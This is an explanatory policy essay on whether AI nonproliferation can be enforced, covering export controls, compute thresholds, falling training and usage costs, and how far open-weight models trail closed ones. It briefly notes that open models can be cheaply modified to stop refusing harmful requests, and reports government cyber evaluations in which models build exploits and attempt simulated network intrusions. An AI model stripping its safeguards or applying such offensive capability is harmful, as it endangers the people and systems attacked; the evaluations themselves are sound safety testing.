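# Whether AI Nonproliferation Is Enforceable as Capabilities Get Cheaper and Spread

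## What AI nonproliferation is and what enforcing it would mean

AI nonproliferation is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities. The term comes from nuclear arms control, in which states have tried for more than half a century to limit how many countries have nuclear weapons. Supporters of AI nonproliferation mostly want to prevent terrorists and criminals from gaining dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a pathogen or break into a power grid's control systems. Some also want to stop rival states from building the most advanced systems. Governments already practise parts of it, chiefly by restricting chip sales. Critics doubt that it can last, because a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it, and because a finished model is a file, which anyone who obtains it can copy.

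### Training, weights and open release

A large AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is noise. The developer feeds the network text, code and images, and a program compares each prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the weights encode a great deal about language, programming and science. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and refuse some requests. The whole process takes weeks or months on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in the process.

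Once a model is trained, anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. A single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training is therefore a conspicuous industrial project, but the weights can be copied and moved like any other file. Although serving millions of customers takes many chips, a small group using the model for one purpose doesn't need that many.

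Developers release models as either closed or open-weight. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers and sells access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests and receive outputs. The developer can watch for misuse, block requests and cut off accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on private hardware and modify them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can recall such a model and that a small team can cheaply make it stop refusing harmful requests. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) reports that American frontier companies have traditionally kept their weights private, but that open-weight models are quickly becoming more popular in the United States and elsewhere.

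### The policies

Chip export controls are the best-established measure. A government forbids the sale of advanced AI chips to certain countries or companies, or requires a licence for each sale. A development licence would apply at a later stage, requiring a company to get permission to train or distribute a sufficiently powerful model. A Senate draft of September 2026 would create something close to this in the United States. It would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block models it judges unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

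Weight security, the protection of closed models against theft and leaks, also counts as nonproliferation, since a stolen model has spread just as a published one has. The remaining measure, a limit on open-weight release, is the most contested. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a coalition of technology companies has rejected a ban on open weights, arguing that intruders can breach closed models too and that concentrating advanced capability in a few of them creates single points of failure. Vagle notes that it is also unclear whether weights are a form of speech under American law.

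A state can evidently enforce a restriction within hours when one company on its territory holds the only copy of a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world, including Americans, whom the order was never meant to reach (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fortune (2026) reported that the models were off by late that night, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the end of the directive to 30 June. If the weights had already been on thousands of private machines, there would have been no single company the department could order to shut the models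 off.

### The argument that nonproliferation is futile

The fullest statement of the critics' case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their case rests on several premises, which are worth considering separately because they are not equally strong and do not all concern the same actors.

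One argument against trying to restrict know-how is that it would come too late, because the technical knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. This seems right about the published methods, but whether a reader could use them to build a frontier model depends on how much of the necessary skill is never published.

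They also write that even the high cost of training a state-of-the-art model is "insignificant" for well-funded organisations and nation states, so only unprecedented international coordination would hold such actors back. The figures in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, suggest that this is too sweeping. Individual training programmes for the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars, projections for late 2027 reach one to three billion dollars per model, and a one-gigawatt data centre requires close to forty billion dollars of capital. The United States, China and a few very large companies can afford that, but most governments could not call it insignificant. The premise therefore holds for only a few actors, though they are the ones that matter most in a race between great powers.

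Narayanan and Kapoor add that better algorithms and cheaper hardware continually lower the barrier to entry, so surveillance of data centres becomes less practical every year and the regime has to grow harsher to stay effective. Their argument depends mostly on this premise, because it implies that the set of actors who cannot build powerful AI keeps shrinking. The other premises describe who can build it today, and a defender of nonproliferation could accept them and still hope to stop everyone else.

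Last, malicious actors such as terrorist groups can ignore a licensing requirement. The firms they would need to buy or rent from cannot ignore it as easily, because they have assets to lose and records that regulators can inspect.

A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) restated the case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They see no equivalent for AI, where they say adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months and publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. They call chip export controls a "modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree, but think such controls do little to keep a dangerous capability from becoming widely accessible.

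Both essays also argue that nonproliferation would do damage even where it worked. If many applications depend on a few approved models, one flaw exposes them all, and a society that relies on keeping AI scarce will be unprepared when the weights leak. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and recover from attacks regardless of who has the tools. This objection concerns whether the policy is wise, which is a separate question from whether it can be enforced.

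### The case for three pillars

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known defence of nonproliferation, appeared in the same year. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They want to use nonproliferation only to keep weaponizable AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. For China and the United States they propose deterrence instead, with each side able to sabotage any AI project of the other's that it finds intolerable.

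Compute security, the pillar the paper develops most, means treating advanced chips as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Inspectors would check that the chips are at their recorded locations. New firmware could let a chip estimate its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and disable itself in the wrong country. The paper expects this to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but not to zero.

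Information security covers the weights and the research ideas behind them. Here too the authors set a limited goal, which is for companies to withstand well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders who would leak a model out of conviction. They consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states, partly because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies and expelling them would do more harm than the espionage. They worry less about theft by a superpower than about publication, which gives everyone the model and cannot be reversed. They therefore propose an international red line against releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

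The remaining pillar, which they call AI security, consists of safeguards on models the public can use: training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking identities so that vetted scientists get more access than anonymous users. To hold developers accountable, they prefer legal liability to licensing, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

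Much of the argument that nonproliferation is futile does not apply to this proposal. The proposal does not try to stop great powers, so it does not matter that they can easily afford training. Terrorists ignore licences, but that matters little if the licence requirement falls on the chip seller. Falling barriers are a more serious objection. Hendrycks and colleagues support chip controls with the finding that training compute and benchmark performance correlate at over 95%. That is good evidence that more compute produces more capability, but it does not show how much compute a particular skill, such as expert virology, will require three years after the first model acquires it, which is the number that matters for a policy aimed at terrorists.

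People also disagree about whether AI has a physical bottleneck. Some claim it has no equivalent of uranium, but Barnett observes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. Both claims can be true, because chips are scarce for someone who needs a hundred thousand to train a frontier model but not for someone who needs eight to run a model that is already on the internet.

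### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the policy researcher Helen Toner provided terms for this difference. A policy with a frontier target concerns the most capable systems of the moment, whatever they can do. A policy with a fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Reaching the frontier costs more with each generation, while reaching a given level gets cheaper from the day somebody first does it.

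Toner illustrates this with an imaginary history of the bomb, in which a small nuclear weapon requires less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. Inspectors start with a few large facilities and end up suspicious of anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology did not. She considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of players who can assemble the giant clusters that frontier training currently requires. Bernardi and colleagues made nearly the same distinction a year earlier. They argued that controls on an absolute level of capability would reach ever smaller actors, perhaps one day individual citizens, while controls on relative performance may remain more feasible.

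Misuse by terrorists falls on the wrong side of this line, which is a problem for the three pillars. One reply is that the frontier still matters because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner accepts this to some extent and in some cases. She treats it as one use of an "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its general availability, when hospitals, utilities and vaccine makers can prepare. She favours limited measures to lengthen this period but objects to a regime that promises to extend it indefinitely.

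"Enforceable" therefore has no single meaning. A control that delays a terrorist group by eighteen months fails if the aim was permanent denial, but succeeds if the aim was to buy time and the power companies used it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), describes each actor as weighing the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. A control that raises the cost changes the decision only for actors near the margin, where value and cost are close. A superpower pays the higher price, and an actor that could never have afforded the capability was no threat to begin with. As costs fall, the capability becomes worth acquiring for more actors, even though the policy has not changed.

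Enforcement is a matter of degree, and any claim about it has to specify which actor the policy is meant to stop (a rival state, a company or a small group), which capability it is meant to withhold (the moving frontier or a fixed skill), and for how long. The duration depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, treats that pace as determining how long present enforcement methods will remain useful. The main proposals differ quite a lot on these points.

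| Proposal | Which actor | Which capability | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pillars (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Terrorist groups and small pariah states | Fixed: weapons-relevant skills such as expert virology | Indefinitely, as Toner reads them |
| Export controls with a frontier target (Toner) | States and companies able to build giant clusters | The frontier, wherever it stands | While frontier training needs such clusters |
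| Adaptation buffer (Toner) | Anyone likely to misuse the capability | Fixed | Long enough to prepare defences |
| International limits on training (Barnett) | Every developer, governments included | Any model that could cause catastrophe or help to build one that could | Until such a model needs too little compute for inspectors to notice |

The following sections apply these three questions to the futility argument and the case for control, covering each route by which capabilities spread and each bottleneck that still slows that spread.

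## How a fixed capability becomes cheaper to build and use

A fixed capability can get cheaper in three ways, and people often quote a figure for one as if it described another. Developers need less compute each year to train a model to a given level, each unit of compute gets cheaper as chips improve, and customers pay less for answers from a finished model of that level. The first two matter to a group that wants to train its own model, while a group that wants to use somebody else's only cares about the price of answers.

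The same formula describes all three declines:

cost(t) = cost(0) / g^t

Here cost(0) is the cost today, t is the number of years from now, and g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If g is 2, the cost halves every year. Because the formula raises g to the power t, a modest difference between estimates of g soon becomes a large difference in predicted cost. After three years, a capability is 27 times cheaper if g is 3 and 216 times cheaper if g is 6.

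### The compute needed for training

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, prefers the term "software progress" in its introduction to the subject, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because the gains come from better training data as well as better algorithms. It estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

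*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This is hard to measure because the best models score close to full marks within a few years or even months of a benchmark's release, and the benchmark can then no longer tell newer models apart. The paper fitted a statistical model that places the capability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one numerical scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Researchers can use this scale to estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same capability. The scale does not assume any particular relation between capability and compute, because such an assumption would settle part of the answer in advance.

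Other estimates range from half that figure to ten times as much. An earlier study by Ho and others (2024) found only a threefold fall each year, but it covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute that published Barnett's paper, looked at models from 2023 to 2025, included the later phases of training, and found a 16- to 60-fold fall. It fitted a line through the models that were the most compute-efficient of their time. In the discussion under it, the author considered whether a few odd models, such as xAI's Grok, drove the result, and replied that the capability brackets without them still show falls of about 16- to 26-fold. The author also conceded that the analysis leaves out closed models whose training compute outsiders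 don't know well, but expected this to make the estimate too low, if anything.

Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. At sixfold a year, it will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year's time, and it will cross below 10^24 after about 2.6 years, since log(100) / log(6) is 2.57. The other estimates give quite different dates:

| Estimate | Fall per year (g) | Compute needed after one year | Time until it needs less than 10^24 FLOP |
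|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study, pretraining only | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, high end | 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 years |

Performing 10^26 FLOP in about a month takes 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, which would make up one of the largest computing facilities in the world. Performing 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes 1,000 of them, which a mid-sized company could rent.

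This calculation rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. It treats g as constant, although the estimates suggest that it has changed. It also assumes that 10^26 FLOP was the minimum the capability required with the best methods available on the first day. Pioneers are often wasteful, and if this one was, imitators start from a lower figure. The calculation counts only the training of the final model and ignores earlier failed runs and small experiments. Most importantly, it assumes that whoever wants the capability has the improved methods, and that an average over benchmarks applies to the particular skill. A skill that depends on scarce laboratory data might become cheaper much more slowly than high-school mathematics, and nobody has measured g for expert virology.

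### The price of that compute

Progress in chips is much slower. Its rate can be inferred from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch AI report. Roodman and Bye find that the price of using AI at a given level falls 13-fold a year, six times faster than the price of compute. They must be comparing rates on a logarithmic scale, because they also find that AI's price falls 54 times faster than electricity's, and dividing 13 by 54 would imply that electricity became more expensive. On a logarithmic scale, "six times faster" means taking the sixth root of 13, so compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year.

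The cost of training is the amount of compute multiplied by its price, so the two values of g multiply (6 × 1.5) and the cost falls ninefold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost about $33 million in a year and about $400,000 in three years. CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, had earlier forecast that the cost of training a model at any given level would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or about fourfold a year. On that forecast, the same run would still cost almost $5 million after three years. A well-funded criminal organisation could pay either sum, but many more groups have $400,000 than have $5 million.

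### The price of using a model

Roodman and Bye measured what they call the price of thought, the lowest cost at which any model reached a given score at a given time. Across five benchmarks covering mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess, the price fell on average 47% a quarter over the past three years, which compounds to 13-fold a year. Their clearest example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

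The average combines rates that vary by task and over time. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. When a level of performance is new, its price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. A formula with a constant g therefore understates the early fall and overstates the later one. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin, which would not lower costs for someone who runs a model on their own chips. Nils Lehr, commenting under the article, raised the related problem that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so they may be subsidizing some of the fall in prices.

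Earlier estimates also showed declines but varied even more. Epoch AI had reported declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the milestone, with a 40-fold fall for GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies a decline of about 64-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

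*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to the high figures. Using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, it finds that quality-adjusted prices fall by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length and their use of tokens (the fragments of text that customers pay for) grows faster than the price of a token drops. The estimate also depends heavily on how quality is measured. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated annual price change shifted by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the headline figure.

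Zhu and Epoch AI measure different things. Zhu's index follows prices across the market, including models that few sensible buyers would choose for a simple job. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest option, which is more relevant to nonproliferation because malicious users can shop around too. But cost per exam question may be a poor guide to the cost of attacking a power grid, which involves long, open-ended work with retries and dead ends.

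A developer doesn't necessarily lose control of a capability when its price to customers falls. OpenAI can refuse to answer a question that costs 0.04 cents as easily as one that costs 30 cents. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because frontier developers also keep cutting the price of any given level of performance. This is a good argument about ordinary customers, who may have little reason to leave a closed service that is both better and cheap. It doesn't apply to people the closed service has refused. Price stopped being an obstacle for them some time ago, and their access now depends on whether a sufficiently capable model exists outside anyone's control.

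### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute to decide which models to cover, because a developer can calculate it before training the model. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk, and the American AI Diffusion Framework, since withdrawn, set one of 10^26 FLOP for "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). California's SB 53, which requires safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, also uses 10^26 FLOP.

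A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time for two reasons. First, developers keep building bigger models, so more of them cross it. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Second, algorithmic efficiency is improving, so models as capable as last year's frontier fall below the threshold. Raising it reduces the number of models regulators have to handle but exempts more capable ones, while lowering it covers more of those capable models but adds to the number regulators have to handle.

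In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations each. Outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

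SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success.) Including this later phase is sensible because it can add a lot of capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical results in pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. However, Anthropic's figures already include reinforcement learning, according to a company clarification that LessWrong user backslashN cites in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Most of the year's Claude models would therefore fall below California's threshold even under the law's broad count.

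The strongest models may still be above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that "most" allows for exceptions such as Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If that guess is right, a sixfold annual gain in efficiency would bring the compute needed for the same capability below 10^26 FLOP in about seven months. The threshold would then cover the first model with that capability but not later ones that match it.

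Anthropic's proposed remedy is to lower the training-compute threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thinks the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure weakens this comparison, because some frontier models are at less than ten times that threshold.

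Sacks is right that lowering the threshold has a drawback, and the delay it gains is also short. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold one-tenth as high keeps covering that capability for about 15 more months. At threefold a year the gain is about two years, and at 16-fold about ten months. After that, the legislature has to lower the threshold again, which brings in more companies and universities. SB 53 makes some provision for this by directing a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027.

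Compute thresholds are still useful for picking out models that merit a closer look, which is the role *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives them. Regulators can then test those models and use other measures to find the ones that the thresholds miss. McCandlish likewise wants rules to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research. Falling compute requirements do more damage to plans that rely on compute alone to find secret projects. BackslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. As a dangerous model takes less compute to build, inspectors have to watch more clusters, and publishing the advances speeds this up.

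### Who gains from efficiency

Better methods and cheaper chips seem to make AI harder to restrict, but they also help the largest developers, who can spend the savings on a stronger model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of the same gain in efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given performance, and the performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher performance with the money it has.

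If methods improve sixfold in a year and compute becomes 1.5 times cheaper, as the figures above roughly suggest, a developer with a fixed budget gets nine times as much effective compute after a year. The largest buyers, however, are spending more each year. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing bill at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023, while OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. Not all of this goes into training, but if the training budget grows at the same rate, a company that quadruples its spending gets 36 times as much effective compute after a year. Both developers have more effective compute than before, but the ratio between the company's and the fixed-budget developer's has quadrupled.

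The gap is a poor guide to when the poorer developer reaches a particular level. If its budget is 1/R of what the pioneer spent, it can afford the same capability after log(R) / log(g) years. With a thousandth of the budget, that takes about 3.1 years at a combined g of nine, or about five at the fourfold decline that CNAS forecast. The pioneer's later spending doesn't affect this delay. The pioneer may have something far better by then, but the capability that first worried the government is still just as dangerous.

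For a fixed-capability target, the access effect matters most, and it weakens the policy every year. The performance effect helps only where a stronger model can protect people from a weaker one. This is plausible for software, where defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers get to them. It is less plausible for an engineered pathogen, because even if a better model designs a vaccine quickly, factories still have to make it and people have to take it. For a frontier target, the performance effect matters more. A state that wants to stay ahead of a rival can tolerate the rival building last year's model, provided that its own developers can still outspend the rival's. In that case, limits on the rival's chips remain partly effective even as algorithms improve.

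Both effects depend on who has the better methods, and Kaplan's disclosure is hard to interpret on this point. If Anthropic needs so little compute because of techniques that everyone will soon know, the access effect is stronger than most people thought and many more actors are within reach of the frontier. If it needs so little because of techniques that only Anthropic has, an outsider with 10^26 FLOP would get a much worse model, and the estimates of g describe the leaders better than they describe the actors nonproliferation is meant to stop. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, which suggests that at least some of the advantage is private for now. He also expects AI to take over more of the algorithmic research, which could speed up progress even if training runs don't get much bigger.

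Developers that spend heavily will usually discover a dangerous capability before anyone else can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore advise them to test for such capabilities and share what they find, so that governments can use the time before others gain them to build defences or, for the most dangerous capabilities, to intervene in their spread.

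## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. This is how long someone refused by every closed service has to wait for a comparable model that nobody controls. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tests used and in the rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

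### How a lag is computed

The calculation is a subtraction of dates, which yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes as

gap = D − T

D is the day an open model comes out, and T is the first day any closed model had scored at least as high on the same scale.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models from different years. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. Other well-known open models had longer lags at release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model.

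After an open model's release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If each new leading open model starts L days behind and holds the lead for P days, the average lag is L + P/2. With a lag of 64 days at release and a new leader every 60 days, the average is 94 days. A release-day figure therefore understates the average lag.

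### The main estimates

Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In May 2026 it put the average for the year so far at four months. For that figure, it took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

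ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level, meaning not significantly behind, if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. This rule is generous to open models, and if the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the average lag is six months. The uncertainty can be large. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, nearly two points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier, but the interval around its score ran from 148 to 159. That range included the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6.

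Governments care more about particular dangerous skills than about general ability, and hacking has been measured the most. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for such skills. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models' lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

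AISI tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with difficulty levels from technical novice to expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them requires 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old.

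Epoch AI's separate index for cyber skills shows a similar lag for a newer model. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute, treats AI models like students sitting an exam. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

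p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. CAISI (2026) gave equal weight to five areas (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a comparison with GPT-5.2 overall, which makes a lag of six months, and with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, which makes four.

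The longest lags come from a comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with at least some private questions. It measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. Based on about 110 such measurements, open models currently trail by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

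### Why the estimates disagree

If the estimates differed only because they covered different models, they would agree about any one model. They don't:

| Test | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Lag of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own choice of benchmarks | 2 months | 2 months or less, on coding |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
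| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Over 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| Overall score, including private tests (CAISI) | 8 months | 6 months |

Developers report the shortest lags. DeepSeek's report showed V4 Pro level with closed models about two months older, while CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5. One reason for the difference is that many public benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish the leading models from one another. On GPQA Diamond, a science exam, CAISI measured 90% for V4 Pro and 91% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Similarly, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by half a point on GPQA Diamond but trailed it by 19 points on PortBench.

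Tuning to public tests probably adds to the difference. A developer can train on questions that resemble a well-known benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. Both practices raise the score more than the ability. Epoch AI considers it plausible that open developers do more of this than closed ones, and says its estimate may understate the gap as a result.

Private benchmarks can overstate the lag. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. To guard against this, CAISI ran the models on its own cloud servers and checked that it could reproduce the developers' published results on some benchmarks. It still found long lags, so faulty hosting cannot explain all of them.

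The measured gap depends on task length as well as secrecy. On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI doesn't know whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. AISI treats results from simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of these networks. They may still be the better guide to misuse, since a real intruder has to complete a whole sequence of steps. However, they have no active defenders, so they are easier for every model than a well-defended company's network would be.

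How Kimi K3 compares with closed models depends heavily on the task. When Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a test of front-end coding, the part of a website or app that users see. Axios covered this under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published joint results on hacking. The models were given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models built the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 built none of this kind. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, although it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

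It is even harder to say whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On yaroslavvb's chart, it peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since narrowed to between two and three and a half months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was smallest with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sources therefore place the widest and narrowest gaps only a month apart, with models from the same company. This may be partly because yaroslavvb scores every model on today's hard benchmarks, on which old models do so badly that their order is mostly noise. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that judging all historical models by one set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark is a product of its era. AISI's finding that the cyber lag has narrowed is better evidence of a trend, since AISI applied similar tests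 in both years, but the finding covers only one skill and a handful of models.

All these lags are also measured from when the public, or at least outside testers, could first use a closed model. Companies have their models for some time before that, and they sometimes hold back the strongest for safety or commercial reasons. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the best existing closed models than these figures suggest, but outsiders can't measure how much further.

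### Months behind and distance from the best

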